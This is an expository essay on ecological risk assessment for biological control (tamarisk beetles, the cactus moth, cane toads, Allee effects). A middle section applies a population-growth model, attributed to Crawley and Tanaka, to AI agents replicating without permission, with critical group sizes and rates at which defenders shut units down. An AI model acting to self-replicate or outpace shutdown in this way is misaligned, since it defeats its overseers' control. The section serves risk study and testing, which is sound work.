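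Regulators treated this failure as a safeguard. In 2005 APHIS began its own program, distributing northern beetles in 13 states and setting up 48 nursery sites from which land managers could spread them. The Coeur d'Alene Press reported that the program excluded New Mexico, Arizona and California because of the flycatcher. In its assessment, APHIS assumed that the flycatcher's range extended only as far north as about the 37th parallel, that the beetles could not survive south of that line, and that they would spread slowly. The researchers put the beetles' limit at the 38th parallel, but their reasoning was the same.

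The assumption about latitude was true of the beetles from China and Kazakhstan in 2001. It was false for the beetles from Crete, which coped better with southern conditions and which the assessment failed to distinguish from the northern beetles. It was also false for the northern beetles' descendants.

### The release at St George

State and local officials in Utah took beetles from a research site at Delta, in central Utah, and released them without a federal permit near St George, in the far southwest, to control tamarisk. St George lies on the Virgin River, which held about 50 of the 1,300 remaining flycatcher nesting sites. Dudley and Bean date the move to 2006, but the court's account implies there was also an earlier release, because USDA had already excluded Utah from its 2005 program over a release at St George. The two sides in the lawsuit disputed whether a USDA employee had encouraged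 the officials or had only explained the rules to them. A 2019 Associated Press story called the release "unintentional" in one version and "unpermitted", which fits the court record, in another carried by Claims Journal (2019).

The failed forecast here was about how people would behave. The federal and state bodies in the program had agreed in 1999 that nobody would move beetles without a permit. The 200-mile rule restricted where USDA could release its own beetles, but each successful site gave anyone with a tamarisk problem a place to collect some.

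In September 2008 USDA learned that beetles had reached the flycatcher's critical habitat, the areas the government designates as essential to the bird's survival. Scientists had known that the beetles might adapt to southern day lengths but, according to High Country News, had expected this to take at least a decade. The beetles were thriving near St George within about two years of the 2006 release.

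The beetles also strip the tamarisk at a bad time for flycatchers, which return from Central America in early summer and choose nest sites while the trees are green. Losing the leaves exposes the nests to sun, dry air and predators. In 2009, 13 of 15 nests in the affected stretch of the Virgin River failed, compared with a usual failure rate of 40 to 50%. In 2010 most of the birds near St George nested in native vegetation, and 30% of nests produced fledglings, up from 13% the year before. These figures come from ten females in 2009 and nine in 2010, too few to establish a trend.

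The government had concluded in 1999 and again in 2005 that the releases were unlikely to harm the flycatcher. Both conclusions depended on the released species and the flycatcher staying apart. The biologists were roughly right about what would happen if the two species met.

### The end of the program and the lawsuits

In early 2009, USDA staff heard at a research conference that beetles were reproducing as far south as the 32nd parallel, close to the Mexican border. That March, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Maricopa Audubon Society sued, and USDA agreed to re-examine the program. On June 15, 2010, APHIS ended the 13-state program and stopped issuing new permits through a memo by Dowdy (2010), the official in charge. APHIS also canceled existing permits to release beetles or move them between states. USDA considered eradicating the beetles but judged that this would cost too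 much, would probably fail and could harm other species.

The two groups sued again in 2013, and the court decided for the government on four of their five claims. It rejected the claim that USDA had unlawfully put the flycatcher in jeopardy, partly because it traced the beetles in the bird's habitat to the Utah officials, whose actions were not federal. The groups won the remaining claim. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to help conserve listed species, and the court held that ending the releases did nothing to repair the damage the beetles were still doing.

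In June 2018, the *Remedial Order* of the US District Court for the District of Nevada gave USDA 15 months to produce a conservation program. APHIS's resulting *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Conservation Program* (2019) committed the agency to fund surveys of the birds and the beetles and to improve maps and models of the habitat, with replanting and other work possible in later years. APHIS also considered quarantining the beetles but decided against it because its powers cover only movement between states and it thought the affected states were unlikely to cooperate. Its notice of the decision, *Availability of an Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2019), attributed the beetles' arrival in flycatcher habitat to greater than expected natural spread and to people moving them on purpose.

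By then the beetles had reached the Verde River in central Arizona, a state forecasters had once thought too hot for them. Matt Johnson, a researcher at Northern Arizona University, told Fonseca that they had probably arrived on clothing, a backpack or a boat, since the nearest known population was probably too far away for the wind to have carried them.

It is still uncertain whether the beetles will harm the flycatcher in the long run. Dudley and Bean point out that 90% of the bird's nests are in native or mixed vegetation and that it is absent from pure stands of tamarisk. They argue that anything that brings back willows will eventually help it. Greg Beatty, a biologist at the Fish and Wildlife Service, doubted that willows would return in the Southwest, because the dams, water diversion and overgrazing that favored tamarisk remain. Early observations supported both views. Willows grew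 more vigorously along the Colorado River after the beetles came, but Russian knapweed, another invasive plant, took over on the lower Humboldt.

*Tamarisk biocontrol using tamarisk beetles* (2010) combined the timing of defoliation with data on flycatcher nests to simulate the effects on breeding birds. It concluded that the long-term outcome depends on how quickly native trees return compared with how quickly tamarisk disappears. Control of the tamarisk itself has been uneven, according to *Long-term monitoring following Tamarix spp. biological control suggests variable success*, which uses records from up to 22 years after release. The flycatcher remains on the endangered list, and an appeals court rejected an attempt to remove it in August 2025 (Doyle, 2025, *Courts cut a snake's critical habitat, retain a bird's ESA listing*).

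### How the beetles evolved

Biologists sampled the beetles at four North American sites seven years after their introduction. Bean, Dalin and Dudley (2012), in *Evolution of critical day length for diapause induction enables range expansion*, found that the critical day length for dormancy had fallen and now varied steadily with latitude. At one site, the change coincided with 16 more days of breeding each year. On the Arkansas River in Colorado, beetles that had gone dormant in late July in 2003 stayed active until mid-August in 2008.

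This change happened through natural selection. Some of the original beetles went dormant a little later than others, and the difference was partly inherited. In the south, the late ones had more time to breed and a shorter wait until spring, so they left more descendants. Northern beetles produce one or two generations a year, so the change took perhaps 7 to 14 generations. It improved the control of tamarisk but also removed the barrier that protected the flycatcher.

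A spreading population can evolve in a second way, because the spread itself changes which individuals breed together. The first beetles to reach new territory tend to be the strongest fliers. They mate with one another, and their offspring may fly even farther. Biologists call this spatial sorting. Beetles at the front also have little competition for food, which favors females that lay early and lay many eggs. But when only a few beetles start each new population, harmful mutations can become common by chance and weaken the beetles at the front.

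Clark, Bitume and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of reproductive life-history and dispersal traits during the range expansion*, tested these ideas on the tamarisk beetle. They collected at least 200 adults from each of eight sites, four at original release areas in the north (the core) and four at the newly established southern limit (the edge). Before measuring the beetles, they bred them all in the laboratory under the same light, temperature and food, a method called a common garden. Any difference that remains after a generation or more in these conditions is probably inherited and not an effect of where the parents lived.

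The researchers weighed 270 females and recorded their egg-laying. They tethered each of 590 males for an hour to a flight mill, a rotating arm that records how often, how far and how fast an insect flies. They had kept some males alone and others in groups of five, and had let about half mate.

| Trait | Core | Edge | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of newly emerged females | 9.65 mg | 10.30 mg | 0.030 |
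| Eggs on the first day of laying | 10.9 | 12.0 | 0.067 |
| Age at first laying | 5.51 days | 5.24 days | 0.058 |
| Unmated males that flew | 84% | 93% | 0.021 |
| Mated males that flew | 86% | 84% | 0.722 |
| Flights in an hour, males kept alone | 1.68 | 2.13 | 0.040 |
| Flights in an hour, males kept in fives | 2.03 | 1.93 | 0.625 |
| Distance flown in an hour | 59.6 m | 69.5 m | 0.083 |

Edge females were heavier and tended to lay earlier and lay more eggs. Each difference was small, but the three traits analysed together differed clearly between core and edge (P below 0.001), with reproduction about 7% higher at the edge. The beetles at the front were therefore not weaker than those behind it. The evidence on flight is less convincing. Edge males flew more only if they were unmated or had lived alone, and their speed did not differ. The researchers measured four aspects of flight under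 several conditions, so a few P values between 0.02 and 0.04 could be partly due to chance. Clark and colleagues describe the effect of spatial sorting as weak.

All the core sites were in the north and all the edge sites in the south, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of spreading from those of adapting to a southern climate. Either way, the beetles now moving through the Southwest differ genetically from those that biologists tested in the 1990s.

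### What has not evolved

None of these changes concerns diet. Stahlke and colleagues write that there are no documented cases in which a control organism's fundamental host range evolved after release. When insects exhaust the weed in the field and feed on new plants, they have not evolved, because they could have used those plants all along. A change in the fundamental range would undermine the tests, which measure the ancestors of the insects in the field.

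The absence of documented cases is reassuring, but biologists have seldom looked for evolution of any kind in released organisms. The tamarisk beetle and the ragwort flea beetle are two of the few examples in weed control. Biologists collected the flea beetle at a low-lying site in Italy and released it at high elevation on Mount Hood, Oregon, in the early 1980s. *Post-introduction evolution in the biological control agent Longitarsus jacobaeae* (Szűcs, Schaffner and colleagues, 2012) compared its descendants with beetles from low-lying Oregon sites and from the Swiss mountains to see how it had adapted to the colder climate. As with the tamarisk beetle, the change concerned climate rather than food.

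Crossbreeding could change an insect's diet faster. The beetles that USDA and its partners released against tamarisk turned out to belong to four closely related species. In laboratory tests, three of the four interbred readily and produced viable eggs. Biologists had found no hybrids among beetles from the native range, where some of the species never meet. When Stahlke and colleagues examined the DNA of 566 beetles from 37 locations and two laboratory colonies, they found hybrids of those three species in the American Southwest. The original host tests could not cover these hybrids, which did not yet exist. The sites with hybrids had more genetic diversity, which may help the beetles adapt further. Stahlke and colleagues warn that the program could become less safe if hybrids proved less specialized than their parents, and they recommend monitoring wherever biologists release several related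 populations.

### The cactus moth

An organism can spread beyond the area it was approved for without evolving. The cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, is a South American species whose caterpillars tunnel through the pads of prickly pear cacti. In the 1920s and 1930s it cleared prickly pear from millions of hectares in Australia. The moth could live on many kinds of prickly pear, but this did not matter there because Australia has no native cacti.

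In 1957 biologists introduced the cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* to the Caribbean island of Nevis to control native prickly pears that had spread across overgrazed pasture. The moth suppressed them. It then spread through the Caribbean, partly on its own and partly because people took it to other islands. In 1989 biologists found it in the Florida Keys, some 1,300 miles from Nevis. It may have flown or drifted across from Cuba, or it may have come in shipments of ornamental cacti, in which US inspectors had already found its caterpillars.

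In Florida the moth attacked native prickly pears and threatened the semaphore cactus, which survives in only a few places in the Keys. It spread north along the Atlantic coast to South Carolina and west along the Gulf coast, reaching Texas by 2018. Mexico, which has dozens of native prickly pear species and grows some for food, eradicated outbreaks on two islands but remains at risk from the US population.

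Biologists had known since the Australian campaign that the moth would eat prickly pears. The mistake was to consider only Nevis. The plants most at risk were in countries that had no part in the decision, and the moth was not discovered in Florida until 32 years after its release, so the people who chose it were not the ones who had to deal with the result. The sea only delayed the moth's spread, and the 200-mile buffer around the flycatchers was even less effective at containing the beetle.

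### Effects through the food web

The flycatcher suffered because the beetle was effective, but a control organism can also cause harm by being ineffective. In the 1970s, biologists in North America released two species of gall fly against spotted knapweed, an invasive plant of pastures and grasslands. The flies lay their eggs in the flower heads, where the larvae spend the winter inside woody galls. The flies were as specialized as the tests had indicated, and they reduced the plant's seed production, but both the knapweed and the flies remained abundant.

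Deer mice discovered the galls and ate the larvae through the winter, when other food is scarce. *Impact of cyber-invasive species on a large ecological network* cites the resulting large increase in mice as an example of how even a plant-eating insect can affect other animals. Deer mice also carry Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that can kill people. In *Biological Control Agents Elevate Hantavirus by Subsidizing Deer Mouse Populations* (2006), the ecologists Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway found about three times as many mice with signs of infection where the flies supplied the extra food. The study did not show that more people fell ill.

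If the flies had controlled the knapweed, their numbers would have fallen with it, as the vedalia beetle's did once it had eaten the scale insects in California's orchards. A specialist that becomes common without reducing its target gives predators a permanent new food supply. Host-range tests cannot detect this risk because it depends on how common the organism becomes and what eats it.

In principle, biologists could look for such effects in advance by mapping which species in a community eat, shelter or compete with which others. *Impact of cyber-invasive species on a large ecological network* simulates the arrival of alien species in an island food web, although it notes that the real test of such models is whether they are reliable enough to guide conservation decisions. *Recommendations for environmental risk assessment of gene drive applications*, which covers the release of mosquitoes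 with engineered genes that spread through wild populations, gives a simpler rule. All species in a community are connected, but those that interact with the target most closely, most often and most exclusively are the most likely to be affected. By that rule, an assessor would have put the flycatcher near the top of the list for tamarisk.

### How often the unexpected happens

The best estimate of how common such surprises are comes from Pearson, Clark and Hahn (2022), in *Evaluating Unintended Consequences of Intentional Species Introductions and Eradications for Improved Conservation Management*. They reviewed 111 cases of deliberate species introduction or eradication worldwide, including biological control and the return of lost species. For each, they recorded which kinds of interaction the researchers had examined, from direct feeding to longer chains of interactions, and which outcomes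 the researchers had reported.

Unintended outcomes occurred in 36% of the cases, or about 40 of the 111, though most of these projects also achieved their purpose. Some of the outcomes were trivial compared with the benefit, and others were serious. Direct effects, such as a released predator eating the wrong prey, caused 68% of the unintended outcomes. Simple indirect effects, such as the gall flies providing extra food for the mice, caused 25%, and more complex pathways caused only 7%. Pearson and colleagues conclude that formally checking the species connected to the target could have predicted most of the surprises.

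Another of their findings weakens that encouraging conclusion. Studies that examined more kinds of interaction reported unintended outcomes more often. The most likely reason is that the other studies missed some, in which case 36% is too low. But researchers may also have studied some cases more thoroughly because something had already gone wrong, which would produce the same pattern without any undercounting. The 7% for complex pathways is the least reliable figure. A long chain of effects is harder to see than a direct attack and is found only if someone studies every link, so the share is small partly because researchers have seldom looked for such chains.

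The tamarisk case shows a different limit. Officials had identified the two-step path from the beetle to the flycatcher before they released any beetles, so they would have learned nothing new from a complete map of interactions. Their errors about when and where the interaction would happen came from the beetle's speed, its evolution and the actions of people in Utah, none of which appears on a map of who eats whom.

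Forecasts of what an organism will eat have therefore earned more trust than forecasts that it will stay where people put it. An assessment that depends on separation should also consider what happens if the separation fails. The Fish and Wildlife Service raised this point when it reviewed the draft plan for the 2005 program, asking USDA to prepare for the possibility that the beetles would spread faster than expected. USDA replied with a monitoring plan in which it promised to work out a response if needed and gave generic examples of possible responses.

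## Numbers released and the threshold for a self-sustaining population

The tamarisk beetle and the cactus moth became problems because their populations lasted. Many released organisms die out, some within weeks. Whether they survive depends partly on climate, luck and the number of individuals released. Some species seem to have a critical number below which a population shrinks even in a good habitat. Crawley and Tanaka argue that groups of AI agents could have one too.

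### How many releases establish

The main record of releases against weeds is iBiocontrol's *Biological Control of Weeds*, a world catalogue that dates from 1982. For insects released against other insects, biologists use the BIOCAT database.

| | Against weeds, to 2012 | Against insect pests, to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 1,555 | 6,158 |
| Species released | 468 | 2,384 |
| Releases that led to establishment | 982 (63.2%) | 2,007 (32.6%) |
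| Releases that largely replaced other control methods | 225 (14.5%) | 620 (10.1%) |

The figure for insect pests is probably too low, because BIOCAT's compilers counted a release with an unknown result as a failure. The figure also includes releases from the 1950s and 1960s, when many practitioners did little study and released any natural enemy with a remote chance of success. In the 1990s, when biologists prepared more thoroughly, more than half of the releases established populations.

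Neither rate measures how often individual populations survive. In the weed catalogue, one entry covers all releases of an organism against a weed in one country, unless the insects came from different sources or the releases were at least five years apart. If biologists release an insect at 50 sites and it survives at one, the entry counts as a success. Individual populations therefore die out more often than the table suggests.

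Of the 468 species in the catalogue, 332 (70.9%) established somewhere. At that rate, about 18.5% of the weed-control organisms that establish also attack nontarget plants, a little below the earlier estimate of 21% based on New Zealand's failure rate.

### Release size

In biology, *propagule pressure* is the number of individuals introduced, whether in one release or several. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies of its effect on establishment in plants, insects, birds and other animals. The effect was positive on average and in every subset of the data they analysed. It was about as strong in controlled experiments as in historical records, which matters because in the historical cases people may have released more individuals of the species they already expected to do well.

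In the eleven experiments with raw data on which releases succeeded, the odds of establishment rose 11.1-fold for every tenfold increase in the number released, with a plausible range of 7.0 to 18.5. If 10 insects had a 20% chance of establishing (odds of 1 to 4), 100 insects would have about a 74% chance by this estimate. Most of the change happened between 10 and 100 individuals. Smaller releases usually failed and larger ones usually succeeded, but not always.

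In one of the largest field experiments, Memmott, Craze and colleagues released a psyllid, a tiny sap-sucking insect, against the invasive shrub broom in New Zealand. They made 55 releases along a 135 km line, with ten releases each of 2, 4, 10, 30 and 90 insects and five of 270. They then followed the colonies for six years.

At the end of the study, psyllids were present at 22 of the 55 sites. Larger releases were more likely to succeed, but size mattered only during the first year. Some releases of two or four insects succeeded, while some large ones failed for reasons unrelated to their size. Within five years, about 30% of the colonies had disappeared because their sites were destroyed. These losses made up roughly half of all failures, and larger releases would not have prevented them.

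The five largest releases used 1,350 psyllids, almost exactly as many as the other 50 releases together. A biologist with a fixed supply must therefore choose between a few strong colonies and many weak ones.

### Repeated releases and climate

According to *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, larger releases mainly reduce the danger from chance events that affect individuals, such as a run of early deaths, while more releases mainly reduce the danger from events that strike a whole colony, such as a storm or plowing. Later arrivals can also add genetic variety to a population that began with few founders. Models of release strategies generally favor either a few large releases or many small ones, as *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests* notes, and the minimum size of each release depends on the species.

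Seehausen, Afonso and colleagues (2021), in *Classical biological control against insect pests*, examined 780 introductions in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East. The more often people had introduced an insect against a given pest, the more likely it was to establish. This may overstate the benefit of repeated introductions, because people are likely to choose an insect that has already succeeded in another country. Biologists tried 74% of insect and pest pairings only once, but they introduced a predatory stink bug against the Colorado potato beetle 19 times in Europe, and it never established.

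Habitat also affects establishment. In the same region, 47.2% of introductions against pests of trees and shrubs established, but only 19.5% of those against pests of herbaceous plants. Seehausen and colleagues suggest that trees give insects a more stable habitat than annual crops do.

Releasing more insects cannot make up for an unsuitable climate. Seehausen and colleagues cite an estimate that climate accounts for about 35% of failed introductions meant to control insects and their relatives. The northern tamarisk beetles that died out in Texas were also poorly matched to their new home. Biologists now often compare the climates of the source and release regions before choosing where to collect an insect.

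### The Allee effect

In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and E. S. Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish kept alone. Biologists now call it an *Allee effect* when individuals do worse as their population gets smaller or sparser. Animals may fail to find mates, lose the protection of a group, or produce too few young to outnumber their predators.

Under a weak Allee effect, a small population still grows, but more slowly than a larger one. Under a strong Allee effect, there is a threshold below which deaths outnumber births, so the population shrinks on average, and declines faster as it moves further below the threshold. *The spread of non‐native species*, a recent review, notes that a strong Allee effect can wipe out a population even in an otherwise favorable environment. It can also slow an invasion, because the few individuals at the front are often below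 the threshold.

Chance alone can also make small releases fail more often, which is hard to distinguish from an Allee effect. Suppose each insect independently has a 90% chance of leaving no lasting descendants. A release of 10 insects would then fail with a probability of 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%, and a release of 100 with a probability of about 0.003%. The larger release does far better, although each insect's prospects are the same at every population size and there is no threshold. To show an Allee effect, researchers must find that average growth per individual is lower in small populations.

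Williams, Brockerhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Probing the role of propagule pressure, stochasticity, and Allee effects*, tested the effect of release size in New Zealand with a leaf beetle used against tradescantia, a weed that covers forest floors. They put patches of potted plants at 30 sites at least 500 meters apart and released two, four, eight, 16, 32 or 64 unmated beetles at each, using each number at five sites. After 19 weeks they counted the pupae, the stage before adulthood. They found none at 11 sites, all of which had started with 16 beetles or fewer.

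Population growth per beetle rose with the size of the release and then leveled off or fell, as expected from an Allee effect combined with crowding. The evidence is weak, because the curve explained only about 17% of the variation among sites and fitted only slightly better than a straight line. Williams and colleagues conclude that chance and an Allee effect probably both affected growth. They suspect that predators or a shortage of mates caused the Allee effect, but they measured neither. Of four earlier field experiments with control organisms, two found an Allee effect and two, including the one with the psyllids, did not.

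The threshold also varies with the species and the place. In *ASCENT*, a computer simulation of a wild population on the island of Príncipe, populations that started with fewer than about 300 individuals collapsed and larger ones recovered. The programmers did not set that number in advance; it resulted from how the simulated animals found mates, moved and survived. At the other extreme, *Microsatellite Data Indicate an Extreme Founder Event with a Single Female Lineage* describes a parasitoid wasp population that apparently descends from one female line. In many insects, a mated female can start a colony alone.

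### A growth model for AI agents

Crawley and Tanaka apply the same reasoning to AI agents that increase their own numbers without permission. Their population consists of *units*, which are running AI systems that can help to add others by starting new systems or recruiting existing ones. A copy of a model's files does not count until it is running and able to contribute, and a controlling agent and its helpers count as one unit if they act as one system. The population loses units when they run out of computing budget, lose access or are shut down.

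The model uses the following symbols. The values in the last column are for an example and do not come from measurements.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of units in the population | Varies |
| τ (tau) | Average length of one attempt to add units | One period |
| q | Chance that a unit working alone succeeds in an attempt | 0.05 |
| p(N) | Chance that N units working together succeed in a joint attempt | 1 − 0.95·N^(−0.05) |
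| κ (kappa) | Average number of units added per existing unit after a success | 0.5 |
| μ (mu) | Share of units lost during one period | 0.1 |
| β (beta) | Collaboration gain, or how quickly failure becomes less likely as the group grows | 0.05 |

If each unit works alone, the population changes at this rate:

τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The left side is the change in the population over one period. On the right, κq is the average number of units that each existing unit adds, and μ is the share that disappears. The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. Its size N doesn't affect whether it grows, because doubling N doubles both gains and losses. With the example values, μ/κ is 0.2 and q is 0.05, so the population shrinks by 7.5% per period whether it has 10 units or 10,000.

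If the units collaborate, they make one joint attempt per period, and q gives way to p(N):

τ · dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population now grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. Since p(N) rises with the number of units, a larger group may grow when a smaller one cannot.

Crawley and Tanaka derive the shape of p(N) by treating an attempt as a search. Adding a unit takes a series of steps, and each step offers several options, most of which lead nowhere. Exploring one step further therefore multiplies the work. They assume that each extra bit of depth resolves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail, and that N units sharing their findings do N times the useful work of one. Together these assumptions give the formula

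p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁)·N^(−β)

where p₁ is the success probability of a single unit. Each doubling of the group multiplies the remaining chance of failure by 2^(−β). When β is 0.05, that reduces the chance of failure by only about 3.4%.

### A worked example

The critical size is the number of units at which p(N) equals 0.2, so that gains balance losses. Setting 1 − 0.95·N^(−0.05) equal to 0.2 gives N^0.05 = 0.95/0.8 = 1.1875. Raising both sides to the 20th power gives N ≈ 31.

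| Units | Chance of success | Gain per period | Loss per period | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 10% | −7.5% |
| 10 | 15.3% | 7.7% | 10% | −2.3% |
| 31 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10% | 0 |
| 100 | 24.5% | 12.3% | 10% | +2.3% |
| 1,000 | 32.7% | 16.4% | 10% | +6.4% |

A group of 10 AI agents dwindles, while a group of 100 identical agents grows, slowly at first and then faster. This is the strong Allee effect, caused here by pooling work rather than by finding mates or sharing defense.

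These percentages are averages, and a real group would also depend on luck because all its units succeed or fail together in a joint attempt. In the example, a success leaves the group 40% larger after losses, and a failure leaves it 10% smaller. At the critical size, one attempt in five succeeds. After one success and four failures, the group has 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 92%, of its original size. The average stays level only because a few lucky groups grow a great deal. A typical group would need about a 24% chance of success to hold steady, which takes roughly 83 units. Groups below 31 could also grow through an early run of successes, just as a few of the smallest psyllid releases succeeded.

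### What would change the result

The critical size is very sensitive to the model's parameters. If defenders find and shut down units twice as fast, μ doubles to 0.2 and the threshold rises from 31 units to about 9,800. Halving κ has the same effect. If κ is no greater than μ, the population cannot grow at any size, because even certain success would not replace the losses. Raising a single unit's success probability from 5% to 10% lowers the threshold from 31 units to about 11.

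The collaboration gain matters just as much, and little is known about it. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to results that OpenAI had published for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a cybersecurity test. The values ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on the agents' reasoning effort. In the worked example, that range would put the threshold between about 12 and 970 units. Each fit rests on three data points, and the test did not involve adding units to a population. Crawley and Tanaka present the fits only as a check that the data do not contradict their formula.

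The formula also assumes part of its conclusion. It makes p(N) approach certainty as the group grows, so as long as κ exceeds μ and collaboration helps at all, a large enough group will take off. Real groups may reach a limit, for example because one coordinator must check everyone's findings. Crawley and Tanaka test this with their main example, in which the threshold is about 463 units. If useful work levels off as the group grows, the threshold rises to about 550, and if the collaboration gain is also low enough, there is no threshold and every population shrinks. If large groups get in each other's way, growth is possible only between about 761 and 2,610 units.

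Growth continues indefinitely in this model because of two assumptions. The first is that κ is constant, so computing power and other resources never run short. Insect populations do not grow without limit, and the vedalia beetles in California's orchards, for example, collapsed. The second is that units disappear at the same rate however many there are. A large group would probably be easier to notice, and a defender who found one unit might then find many others. A shortage of resources or a rising rate of loss could stop growth at some size, though not necessarily before the group had caused harm.

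The assumption that each success adds units in proportion to the size of the group receives less attention but may matter most. It is reasonable if one discovery lets every member start new units at the same time, but a success might instead make room for only a fixed number of units. If each success added ten units regardless of group size, with the other example values unchanged, a single unit would still grow on average, but there would be no critical size and no takeoff. The population would settle at about 18, because gains could never exceed ten units per period while losses would keep rising with the population.

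No one has observed a takeoff, and Crawley and Tanaka do not say whether any current group of agents is near a threshold. As partial support for their account, they cite an experiment with up to 1,024 agents reproducing software. The success rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of agents, much as their formula predicts over a limited range. This is evidence that collaboration helps with a demanding task, but it does not show how gains and losses would compare outside a laboratory.

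### What a small test can show

If the model is even roughly right, a test on a few units can reveal danger but cannot rule it out. If a small group grows, a larger one will normally grow too, but a small group's decline does not show what a larger group would do. In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, every population declines in laboratory tests of up to 16 units, although 500 units of the same model would grow.

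If biologists had released only two or four tradescantia beetles at each site in New Zealand, most releases would have failed, and they might have concluded that the species could not live there. In the actual control program, releases of around 200 beetles established at several sites and spread. Biologists want to exceed the threshold for a self-sustaining population, whereas AI developers would want to keep their agents below it.

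The gap between the number of agents tested together and the number used together is already large. OpenAI deployed about 10,000 agents at once to work on a mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes equations, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. The tasks differ, and agents working on mathematics are not trying to multiply. But a developer who wanted to know whether 10,000 agents were below the threshold would have to extrapolate more than 600-fold from the published results.

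Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments while measuring κ, μ and how success changes with group size. Developers would have to repeat the measurements for each new model, since more capable agents have a lower threshold. The estimated critical size would also apply only to the defenses and resources present in the test, much as a release size that works for a beetle in one climate may fail in another.

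## Why some releases could not be undone

Once a released population can sustain itself, it persists after the releases stop. To undo the release, people must find and remove every individual, and they have rarely managed this with a species that has spread widely. The cane toad in Australia is the best-known example of a release that could not be undone.

### Why Australia released the cane toad

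The cane toad is a large South American toad whose poison kills many of the animals that eat it. In the 1930s Queensland's sugar growers were losing cane to scarab beetles, whose grubs eat the roots. Sugar scientists had already moved the toads from the Caribbean to Hawaii to control similar pests. In June 1935 Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist with Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, caught 102 toads in Hawaii and took them to an enclosure near Gordonvale, in the state's far north. According to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, 101 survived the journey. They bred so quickly that 2,400 toads were ready for release on August 19.

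According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, nobody had studied how the toads might affect the environment, and the Bureau had not even established that they would eat the beetles. The plan still had wide support. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* lists among the plan's backers a published scientific paper, international reviewers, the national science agency, the sugar industry and the prime minister. The cactus moth had recently cleared Australia's prickly pear, which made biological control look like the answer. A press report from the period, quoted by the State Library of Queensland, argued that there was no evidence the toad would do harm, but nobody had looked for any.

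Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, warned that the cane toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. Other scientists called his fears biologically impossible and accused him of bias. He persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases, but Queensland's government and the press objected, and Prime Minister Joseph Lyons lifted the ban in 1936.

The plan was flawed because the grubs live underground and the adult beetles fly, while toads hunt on the surface. A cage test might have missed this, because a toad shut in with beetles would probably eat them, but feeding toads to a few native lizards would have shown that toads were poisonous to them. *A famous failure* (Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, 2020) compared sugar production before and after the release and found no significant increase. It suggests that the toads may even have helped the beetles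 by eating ants and poisoning lizards that preyed on the beetles. The toads may also have increased the number of rodents that eat cane.

### How the toads spread and changed

Cane toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometers of Australia. *Choose your meals carefully* reports that yellow-spotted monitors, large lizards that eat frogs, declined by more than 90% where the toads arrived. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues surveyed 45 sites for *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* (2021) and found no recovery at most of them, although toads had been at some for up to 80 years. The toads had little effect on the lace monitor, a related lizard of the east coast.

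*Constructing an Invasion Machine* reports that the toads advanced 1 to 15 kilometers a year in the first decades and later 55 to 60 kilometers a year. To see what had changed in the toads themselves, Shine, Alford and colleagues combined 44 studies that radio-tracked a total of 650 toads (*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, 2021). In French Guiana (part of the toad's native range), Hawaii and eastern Australia, toads moved little. Across tropical Australia, the average distance rose from about 20 meters a day to about 200 at the invasion front.

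Part of this change is inherited, because offspring raised in captivity also differed in how they moved. The cause appears to be the same spatial sorting that may have affected the tamarisk beetle, but the effect was much larger in the toads. Toads at the front probably stopped returning to the same shelter each morning first, and only later began to travel farther each night. Data from French Guiana rule out the possibility that toads in long-settled areas had slowed down while those at the front had stayed the same.

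The change did not happen everywhere. On Australia's southern front, where nights are cold, the advance has stayed below 10 kilometers a year. Hawaii had little empty habitat for the toads, and its porous volcanic soil makes long journeys risky, so a biologist who studied them there before 1935 would have seen an animal that seldom went far. But the ability to travel was already there. According to Shine and colleagues, all cane toads can disperse quickly under some conditions, though only those in Australia's northwest do so routinely.

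### What makes a release permanent

The most basic cause is that organisms reproduce, so removing some of them may have no lasting effect. A female cane toad lays thousands of eggs at a time, so a few survivors can replace a large catch. In Cape Town, the related guttural toad has been spreading through the suburbs since about 2000. *Herping the African Continent* reports that an eradication program removed more than 5,000 toads and thousands of eggs and tadpoles between 2010 and 2015, but that the species was still spreading.

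A population can also outgrow the area that people can search. Cane toads did so early, because they moved out of the cane fields into country with few roads or people. Judy Dunlop of Curtin University studied what would happen if they reached the Pilbara, a vast dry region of Western Australia. She concluded that removing them from there would be "virtually impossible" and cost billions of dollars.

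Harm often becomes visible only after the population has spread. The first survey of the cane toad's effects on Australian wildlife appeared in 1975, 40 years after the release, and the national science agency began studying toads and northern wildlife about 20 years after that. The cactus moth turned up in Florida decades after its release on Nevis. In both cases a small search might once have succeeded, but nobody had a reason to start one.

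An eradication campaign can nearly succeed and still fail because the last survivors are hard to find. *Eradication of Yellow Crazy Ants, Anoplolepis gracileps Smith, from Lismore* describes a campaign against an invasive ant in the business district of an Australian town. The team used baited traps and sniffer dogs, but some ants apparently survived the poison, possibly as pupae. They went undetected until the colony had grown again.

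Suppose there are 1,000 animals and each search removes 90% of those remaining. The first search removes about 900. After three searches, an average of one animal is left, and the chance that at least one has survived is 63%. A fourth search lowers that chance to about 10%, but it covers the same ground as the first and removes, on average, less than one animal. This assumes that the animals do not breed between searches and that the survivors are no better at hiding than the others. Goats seek one another's company, so hunters in the Galápagos Islands fitted captured goats with radio collars, released them, and followed them to the last hidden groups.

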